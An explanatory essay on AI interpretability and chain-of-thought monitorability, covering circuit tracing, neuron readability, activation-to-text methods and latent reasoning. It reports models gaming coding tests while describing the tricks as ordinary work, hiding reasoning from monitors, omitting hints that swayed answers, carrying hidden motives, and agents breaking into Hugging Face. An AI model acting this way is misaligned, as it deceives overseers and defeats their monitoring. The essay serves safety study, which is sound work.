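Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit that is nearly the smallest is also hard. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. The same assumption rules out having a fast method for every percentage margin, however small, even if the methods get slower as the margin shrinks. Under related assumptions, allowing methods that use randomness and are usually right doesn't help. But these theorems don't exclude a fast method that always finds a circuit at most twice as large as necessary, and many researchers would be happy with one.

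### Why trained networks may be easier

All of these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no method is fast for every network. The networks in the proof were constructed to encode puzzles about acquaintances and were never trained. A method could fail on all of them and still work well on the networks that people use.

Real instances of NP-complete problems are often easier to solve than the worst case. Programs that plan timetables and delivery routes solve large examples every day, because real examples have regularities that specially constructed ones lack. Training may leave similar regularities in a network, as the experiments on separate parts suggest. Adolfi and colleagues recommend looking for methods that use extra knowledge about the structure of the problem, or that apply only to certain kinds of network. No one has proved that trained networks are easy to explain,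 though, and some may well be hard.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested what can be proved about circuits in small networks that classify images. The usual way to find a circuit is to start with the whole network and switch off one part at a time, leaving a part off if the outputs stay nearly the same for a sample of inputs. Instead of relying on a sample, Hadad and colleagues required a verification program to prove that the whole network and the candidate circuit, given the same input, never differ in output by more than a set amount for any input close enough to the chosen images.

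On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, only 46.5% of the circuits from the usual method matched the network throughout that range of inputs. On three other collections, the figure was between 9.5% and 27.6%. With the new method it was 100%, because each circuit came with a proof. The new circuits were only slightly larger, averaging about 19 filters on CIFAR-10 instead of 16 (a filter is a group of neurons that looks for one visual pattern all over the image). But finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

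Hadad and colleagues also looked for the smallest circuits, which a search that switches off one part at a time can miss. Suppose a circuit has three parts, and two of them cancel each other out. Removing either one alone breaks the circuit, so the search stops at three parts, even though the third part works on its own.

To get around this, they searched for small groups of parts from which every working circuit must include at least one. The smallest selection with at least one part from every group therefore can't be larger than the smallest working circuit. This holds as long as adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, and they identified conditions that ensure this. In some runs, the circuit they had already found was exactly as large as that selection, which proved that no smaller working circuit existed. Finding the smallest selection is itself an NP-complete problem, but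 existing programs often solve it quickly.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Hadad and colleagues say that verification programs can't yet handle the most advanced models. Their guarantees also apply only to inputs close to the images they chose. A proof that 19 filters can replace a whole network doesn't show what those filters detect or how they work together.

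## How much of a language model's inner working can be read today

Hadad and colleagues could prove that a circuit matched its network because their networks were tiny. Researchers who study large language models must rely mainly on experiments. They guess what a part of the model does, alter it, and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They have explained a few short computations fairly convincingly this way and attached plausible labels to a great many parts.

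### Neurons with several meanings

An obvious way to read a network is to show it many inputs and note which ones strongly activate a given neuron. If a neuron in an image model responds to dogs and to nothing else, it probably represents dogs. But many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. One neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014, responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* gives the long-standing interpretation that cats and cars share nothing that would explain this and the neuron has several meanings.

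Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observed behavior from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. According to the theory of superposition, a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* shows how two neurons could represent five concepts. Outputs of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", outputs of 1 and 0.5 mean "apple", and three other combinations represent the remaining concepts. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If "dog" and "heart" are both present, the combined outputs may look like "apple".

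If this theory is right, researchers should look for the patterns, or features, rather than read single neurons. From 2023 on, they used sparse autoencoders to break a network's activity into these features. The early results were encouraging. In a very simple model with 512 neurons, for example, one feature seemed to stand for "God".

Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes researchers' disappointment when they moved on to full-size models. Teams that mapped the same model got different results. Features were also vaguer than their labels, so one labeled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. In practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than simpler methods.

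### Circuit tracing

Even a perfect list of features would not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method Anthropic developed to find the connections between features.

The team first builds a replacement model that keeps the original's attention but swaps the neurons for a much larger set of features, up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train the features to reproduce the neurons' contribution at each layer, with a penalty for having many features active at once. As a result, only about a hundred are active at each token, few enough for a person to look through.

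For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was harder than predicting ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the replacement model got wrong at each layer and hold attention at the pattern it had in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The researchers can then draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each token and each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. The strength of an arrow is the feature's activity multiplied by a weight. For example, a feature with an activity of 4 contributes 2 to a later feature if the weight between them is 0.5. With attention fixed, the contributions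 to a feature add up, so the researchers can see where its activity came from.

In one example, the prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model continued with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for the word "Digital" activate features that favor a D in the right position, and features for the other two words do the same for A and G. The letter features then activate others that favor "DAG" as a whole. Separate features respond to being inside an acronym and to the N that is already there. The group is fictional, so the model can't have memorized its acronym, and the graph gives a believable account of how the model assembled it.

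The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which words the model attends to, which their method can't explain because it holds attention fixed. The graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why.

The tidy picture of three paths is also heavily simplified. Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential parts, which typically leaves a graph with a tenth of the features and other nodes that explains 20% less of the model's behavior. This graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and the simplified diagram combines similar features into named groups.

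The replacement may also reach the right output through different internal steps from the original. To test for this, the team strengthens or weakens a feature's pattern inside the original model and checks whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues found that the changes generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which takes two steps. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step and did not just recall a stored link between Dallas and Austin.

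TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes another example, a rhyming couplet. The researchers supplied the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's next line ended in "rabbit". The word "rabbit" was already active inside the model at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to find a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

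Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them useful insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and nobody knows whether the model handled the other prompts with similar mechanisms that the method missed or with something much messier.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Training millions of replacement features takes a lot of compute, and the result only approximates the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for circuits made of the model's own neurons, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with roughly 460,000 neurons.

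Their main test was whether the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the right verb is "does", not "do", although the plural "managers" is closer. The team estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's preference for the right verb, and kept the neurons with the highest scores as the circuit. To check the circuit, they replaced the output of each neuron outside it with that neuron's average output, so that those neurons no longer carried information about the specific sentence.

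A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and one of about 200 preserved nearly all of the model's preference. The reverse test, averaging out the circuit and leaving the other neurons alone, almost eliminated the preference.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than features, partly because researchers measured each layer's output after its neurons had been mixed together. When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap. The team also repeated the study of cities, states and capitals, and found small sets of neurons that did jobs such as linking a city to its state. Altering these neurons changed the model's answer.

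Two hundred neurons out of 460,000 is very few, but they carry out only part of the process. The experiment left attention working normally, and attention has to carry the information that "athlete" is singular to the place where the verb goes. The test sentences also all followed one of four fixed templates. A smaller circuit may exist, because the team took the neurons with the highest scores, but finding the smallest one is hard in general.

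### The dispute over readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that most neurons in modern language models are readable as they are. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. His essay reinterprets that neuron as a detector of V shapes, such as the pointed outlines of a cat's face and of the front of a car seen at an angle.

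According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes reduce its output. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

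People can find a common thread in almost any list of things, so a new label is worth little until someone tests it on other cases. The V shape does reasonably well because it accounts for the pool table and the train, which "cats and cars" does not. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

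Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things as well. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron mixed unrelated things. Recursive generalization combines concepts because each is related to another, rather than because they rarely occur together, as in superposition. If Cammarata is right, people can make sense of the combinations by finding how the concepts are related.

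He supports the argument with counts of readable neurons, which press reports have often compared with a much lower figure from 2023.

| Year | What researchers examined | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | All 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model | A short explanation written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's output | 1.7% |
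| 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL | The neuron had one main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba | The pole had one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |

*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports the 5,203 successes behind the 2023 figure. The blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B in *I Can See Everything*. About 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata and his colleagues did not yet understand another 2–4%.

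The criteria changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the rise doesn't measure progress. In 2023, an explanation had to predict much of the neuron's output, including its response to odd cases. A neuron with one clear meaning could fail because GPT-4 described it badly. In the newer counts, a neuron can have secondary meanings that its label doesn't mention and still pass. HeadTopics notes that the figures for Qwen3-32B also depend on the thresholds chosen.

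Counting poles instead of neurons raises the number further. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can have a negative output as well as a positive one, and Cammarata counts the two sides separately. A neuron that did one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative would count as two readable poles. Qwen3-32B is also much larger than GPT-2 XL, and he reports that neurons in larger models tend to have narrower meanings.

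The two counts for GPT-2 XL are easier to compare because they cover the same model. The difference between 1.7% and 70% must come from better tools and looser criteria, but nobody has published how much each contributed. The sample size is a minor problem, since with 500 random neurons the true share by Cammarata's criteria is probably within about 4 percentage points of 70%.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected to the criteria. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries that researchers can understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found everything. Hindustan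 Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, responded to the essay with a parable and did not accept its conclusions. thezvi interprets this response as a sign that Yudkowsky considers such a disaster slightly less likely than he did before.

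Showing that a neuron represents only one concept on any given input would not decide between the two theories, because superposition also relies on combining concepts that rarely occur together.

Cammarata seems to have shown that researchers gave up on neurons too early. What the offshoots do matters more than whether 90% is the right figure. A label that covers a neuron's main function is enough for many purposes, but someone looking for rare and dangerous behavior may need to know what else the neuron does.

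### Turning inner states into text

Labels for single neurons still leave the reader with hundreds of thousands of small facts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to translate a model's whole inner state, meaning the list of numbers it has for one token at one layer, into a few paragraphs.

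The method uses two more copies of the language model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an inner state as a list of numbers and writes a text about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from this text alone. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. If the reconstructor succeeds, the text must contain much of the information in the inner state.

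This reward doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalized the verbalizer for straying too far from normal language. To test for such a code, they paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

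The reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average state and 1 is perfect. The texts therefore miss 20–40% of the variation in the numbers. The share of important information they miss could be higher or lower, because the size of a difference in the numbers may not reflect how much it affects an answer.

The team tested the method on the couplet about the carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. The reconstructor then turned both versions into numbers, and the researchers added the difference to the model's inner state. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The text evidently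 captured something that influenced the rhyme, but not the complete mechanism.

In another case, researchers combined two methods. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was processing the question, and it later outweighed the feature for the tool's answer.

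Such confirmation is necessary because the texts contain false claims at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. One text for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Researchers can catch such errors by looking at the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring tokens.

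Even unreliable texts can be useful as leads. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive, and an automated auditor had to discover it without seeing the training data. The auditor failed most of the time, but it succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the new method, compared with less than 3% without it.

The method takes too much computation to run on every token of a long conversation, because the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens about each state. Each text describes a state at only one layer and doesn't show how earlier layers produced it or how later layers use it. The verbalizer is also a language model, and is no easier to read than the one it describes.

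### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic released in July 2026, estimates which words an inner state makes the model more likely to write, now or later, and gives them as a list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains the method.

For each layer, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in each number would affect the score of every token in the vocabulary, at the current position and all later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 texts. Suppose that raising one number by 1 raises the later score for "rabbit" by 4 in one text and by 2 in another, so the average effect is 3. If the number is 5 in a new text, it contributes 15 to the lens's score for "rabbit". The lens adds up the contributions of all the numbers in the state, adjusts their scale, and ranks the words. (A Jacobian is the mathematical name for a table of such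 effects.)

The averaging removes effects that depend on a single text and leaves the state's general tendency to make the model use a word, whether or not the word appears. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. The lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In another test, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code.

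The lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, and many important concepts take several tokens. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly show the next word. Even in the layers between, most of the model's features lie outside the part of the inner state that the lens reads.

This part appears to matter for some kinds of thinking. When the researchers suppressed it, the model could still write fluently and process its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares it to the things people can deliberately think about and describe, as opposed to the unnoticed brain activity that keeps them upright.

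Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives an example of what the lens does not show. A model that has detected that a text is in Spanish seems to use that fact in two separate ways, one for explicit statements and flexible reasoning about the language and the other for automatic processing of the text. Altering what the lens reads disrupts the statements and reasoning but not the automatic processing, so a researcher who relied on the lens alone would miss the second use.

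*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic requested, concludes that the lens could become a standard tool for auditors, partly because it is easier to make than sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders. The reviewer would not be surprised if the lens failed to help in any particular investigation, but adds that basically no existing technique helps reliably.

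### From named parts to a whole computation

A label for a neuron describes when it is active. To follow a computation, a person also needs to know how the neuron affects later ones and which others it works with. Nanda made this point in reply to Cammarata, according to HeadTopics. Unlabeled parts are also a problem. An active neuron uses one pole at a time, so if 10% of poles lack a single main function, a typical circuit of 200 neurons would contain about 20 neurons using such a pole.

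Circuit tracing shows connections, but applying it to a whole answer takes a long time because each attribution graph explains the choice of only one token. If an answer has 600 tokens and each graph has 300 nodes after pruning, someone who spent one minute on each node would need 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. The result would still leave out a good part of the behavior and would not explain why attention moved information where it did.

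Cammarata expects the work to become easier over time. He compares a network to a crossword, in which each solved clue limits the possible answers to the others, and thinks that understanding all of a network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most. But Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, as saying that much of what neural networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Cammarata's prediction also depends on AI being able to do most of the labeling, since no person could label all the neurons in a large model by hand.

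A more modest goal is to notice most of what a model represents, without tracing how it all fits together. Introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin suggested that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people to manage, as long as they also used other methods. That would be enough to pick up a theme that recurs throughout an answer, such as a suspicion that the situation is a test, but much less useful for following an argument. If researchers have an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of detecting each concept, and the misses are independent, they would find every link in a chain of ten only about 12% of the time.

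## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it got its answer

An attribution graph takes hours to read and explains only one token, so people who want to know how a model reached an answer usually read its chain of thought. This text is mostly in ordinary words and leads up to the whole answer. How faithfully it reflects the network's internal steps depends partly on whether the model had to write anything down to reach the answer.

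### Why the text carries information

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and information moves through them only upward. Attention brings in results from earlier tokens, but only from lower layers, so it can't extend the series of steps. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives 100 layers as a rough figure for today's leading models. Such a model can calculate through at most 100 layers before it has to produce a token. That token then enters the first layer as part of the next input, and the calculation can continue for another 100 layers. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working for a hard math problem.

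In the cellular automaton Rule 30, there seems to be no way to find the color of the middle cell in row 1,000 without computing the earlier rows one by one. If each layer of a 100-layer model could compute one row, the model could reach row 100 without writing anything, but to reach row 1,000 it would have to write down an intermediate result at least nine times. The text must contain those results in some form, although people may not be able to read them.

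Developers train models to use this working space through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training rewards the final answer and doesn't directly supervise the written reasoning. The reasoning may therefore contain things that developers would have penalized in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

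The argument from layers applies only to tasks that need more steps in a row than the model has layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out in a single pass that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, so any reasoning it wrote about that question might have played no part in the answer.

Two examples in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, show the difference. In the first, researchers told Astra to do a programming job while secretly solving math problems that it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a second AI that read its reasoning and watched its actions always noticed the math. In the second, researchers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told Astra to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near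 the window, then answered correctly.

### Testing the text with planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models were then more likely to answer A on a new question, and they wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making AI decisions auditable, cites this work as evidence that written reasoning can misrepresent what led to an answer.

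Later studies use the same idea. Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 questions twice, once plainly and once with a note that a professor favors answer C. The model switches to C on 200 questions and mentions the note in its written reasoning on 50 of them, or 25%. But models choose partly at random among likely tokens, so some answers would have changed without the note. If repeating the plain questions shows that about 20 of the 200 switches would have happened anyway, those cases are excluded because the note didn't cause them. The rate is then 50 out of 180, or about 28%.

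Anthropic ran such a test in 2025 on two models that write long reasoning before they answer, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's text mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's text 39% of the time. The text evidently often leaves out something that affected the answer, though the steps it does include could still be accurate. The test also covers the kind of influence that is least likely to need writing down, because a model can use a hint without a long series of steps.

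Other researchers alter the model's written reasoning instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the answer could stay the same. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a more recent study that examined models' inner activity while they wrote. Some had reached an answer early and then kept producing reasoning that didn't affect it. Such reasoning may still be a good argument that helps someone check the answer, but it doesn't show how the model got there.

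*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint test on several families of reasoning models and found much higher rates of acknowledgment, though the rates depended on the marking method. A Claude Sonnet model classified 69.7% of the texts as acknowledging the hint, while a program that combined keyword searches with another model classified 82.6% that way. For hints that invited the model to agree with somebody's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The increase since 2025 could therefore come from the models, the hints or the marking. In every family, the texts were less likely to acknowledge hints that worked by social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule.

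The study also found that models often acknowledged a hint in their reasoning and then left it out of the final answer. GPT-6 Astra did something closer to the reverse in an OpenAI test that used health questions. Researchers planted a change in the questions that shifted Astra's answers. Its reasoning gave grounds that looked independent of the change, but its final answers cited the planted material more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

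### How much current models leave out

Hints are only one way to test what a model's text reveals. In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations of three types, in which a second AI reads the text. In the first type, it tries to tell whether a planted change affected the answer. In the second, it tries to identify the steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires a certain theorem. In the third, it predicts something about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

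In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor." Six months later, its test results for GPT-6 Astra were clearly worse than those for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and more often wrote little or nothing. When both models wrote similar, substantial amounts, the gap mostly closed, although Astra's reasoning was still less informative in two of the tests, including the one with health questions.

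Astra also needs less written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on competition math problems without allowing any written reasoning. According to the system card, Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take people about 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra's result may be too high if the model saw some of the problems during training.

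OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies what affects how much a model's written reasoning reveals. The better a model predicted text before any reinforcement learning, the more it could solve without writing out its reasoning. Some changes to the network's design also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how much the reasoning reveals, but expect it to reveal less as models become more intelligent. AISI reached a similar view from its own testing in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

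### Whether people can still read it

Researchers treat legibility, or how easily a reader can follow the text, as a separate question from faithfulness, because a faithful text can be unreadable and a clear one can be false.

Reinforcement learning could plausibly make the text harder to read. If only the answer is rewarded, nothing in the training preserves grammar or everyday vocabulary, and each extra token takes computing time. In the system card's samples, GPT-5.5 already leaves out words, though they are easy to supply. It began one answer with "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction." According to Astral Codex Ten, some Chinese models mix English and Chinese, and other models develop their own jargon.

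AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and had more phrases with unclear meanings. It was still generally understandable, and AISI thinks some of the odd phrases would make sense to a reader who knew the context. Those results come from single exchanges, and preliminary evidence suggests the reasoning becomes less legible later in long tasks. Because AISI compared finished models, the results don't show how much of the difference is due to reinforcement learning.

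Clearly written reasoning can also mislead. In coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of trick as ordinary work to organize code into modules. OpenAI considers Astra's wording somewhat more ambiguous and doesn't take it as proof that the model was hiding anything.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that on longer tasks the November model may carry abbreviations and jargon from its reasoning into its final answers. OpenAI suggests that developers tell the model to write for someone who hasn't followed the work.

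Researchers often measure legibility by asking people or a strong AI model whether they can follow a text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that a text may seem coherent line by line but skip crucial steps that only a strong model can fill in. A strong judge would fill them in without noticing. For people trying to follow a model more capable than they are, the better test is whether a weaker reader can use the text.

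### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A model can put only a little information into each token it writes. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while an inner state of 4,000 numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64,000 bits. In 2024, Hao and colleagues proposed a method that uses the last layer's output, a list of numbers, directly as the next input instead of turning it into a token. The model can repeat this several times before it returns to ordinary text. These steps leave no words to read, so a person who wanted to follow them would need methods such as circuit tracing.

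*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of such methods, argues that written reasoning is often redundant and that language makes a model work one word at a time. A list of numbers can represent several possible lines of thought at once. Some researchers doubt that models use the numbers this way. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a paper whose title is a question about whether these states "think" at all.

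A related method is the looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth, which runs the numbers through some of the same layers several times before the model produces a token. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer network that goes through layers 2 and 3 three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, for a total of eight steps. Looping adds steps between one written token and the next, though the added steps are no harder to read than those of an ordinary eight-layer network.

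At least one leading model appears to use loops. In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Astra still writes words between passes, so its design is much less radical than the one Hao and colleagues proposed. In the Rule 30 example, doubling the depth from 100 layers to 200 would reduce the number of written results from nine to four. The Turkish site Mynet, citing TechCrunch's account of The Information's report, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique.

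Loops are unlikely to explain all of Astra's progress in reasoning without text. Astra scored more than eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's test, but unless Sol was far shallower than GPT-4, Astra is much less than eight times as deep as Sol. Astra probably also does more useful computation in each layer, which would fit the idea that models that predict text better need less written reasoning.

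### Whether readable reasoning will last

Models' written reasoning has proved useful despite its gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Fortune that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that if one company adopts loops, others may follow and extend them until models no longer need to write out their reasoning.

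The motive for using loops would be cost, because they can get better performance from a smaller, cheaper model, and many businesses complain about the price of the best ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns that technical and commercial pressures could end people's ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading it, and Korbak and colleagues describe that ability as possibly fragile.

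There are also reasons to expect models to keep reasoning in words. Astral Codex Ten argues that models learn to do so because they train on huge amounts of human writing, including examples of people thinking through problems. No comparable record exists of thinking in lists of numbers, and developers can't yet train a model to loop until it finishes a hard problem. Loops also use computing time. If that time is fixed, a model that uses more of it on each token can write fewer tokens, so at some point another loop helps less than another word. But this tradeoff depends on current training methods, and better ones could change it.

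Pachocki expects the text to become harder to read for reasons unrelated to loops, and the evidence from 2026 supports this. As long as a model's depth is limited, long enough work has to pass through the text. But the amount of work a model can do without writing has grown quickly, and limited depth doesn't guarantee that the text will be in plain English. Reasoning therefore seems most likely to stay readable for the longest problems and least likely for the short decisions within them. The trend continued in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra concealed more from readers of its reasoning than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests, according to the OpenAI report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

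Developers could make more of the reasoning visible by using a smaller model that writes out more of its steps. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to follow but needs more computation, which raises costs and slows answers for a company that handles millions of requests.

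## Whether AI uses concepts that people cannot learn

A model could write out its reasoning completely and honestly, and people still might not understand it if it relied on ideas they didn't have. Some ideas are just new to people. Pierucci and colleagues, for example, cite work on research proposals that scientists were unlikely to think of but can understand and judge once they read them. Other ideas take long training to learn, like the patterns that a chess master sees and a beginner doesn't. There could also be ideas that no person could learn, however long they studied and whoever taught them.

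AI would be essentially opaque to people only if it used ideas that nobody could learn. Deutsch's view of people as universal explainers implies that no such ideas exist, apart from those that need too much time or memory. An experiment can show that an idea is learnable if even one person learns it, but it can't easily show that an idea is unlearnable, because the people who failed may have needed a better teacher or more years.

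One argument that AI could use concepts people cannot learn is that people can handle only about four interacting variables at once. They usually get around this limit by grouping items into chunks, but they could not do so if a network relied on a combination of 50 measurements in which each altered the effect of all the others, because no group of them would behave as a unit. The network could use this combination because it has all the numbers available at once. Still, people recognize a friend's face from a combination of features that few of them could describe, and practice might likewise teach someone to use a concept that nobody could work through consciously. That person would be able to predict the network's answers but not explain them.

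### Asking a model about things the camera doesn't show

People may be able to get the information they need from a model without learning its concepts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video would look best to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake while the predicted video still looks perfect. But if the model predicts that video because it has worked out what the thief will do, it must represent the swap somewhere internally. The problem is how to train the model to report the swap.

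Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output to the model, a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The model may not have anything that corresponds to this question. It might record what is at each set of three coordinates in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. An honest reporter would search the coordinates for the diamond and choose the phrase that describes where it is.

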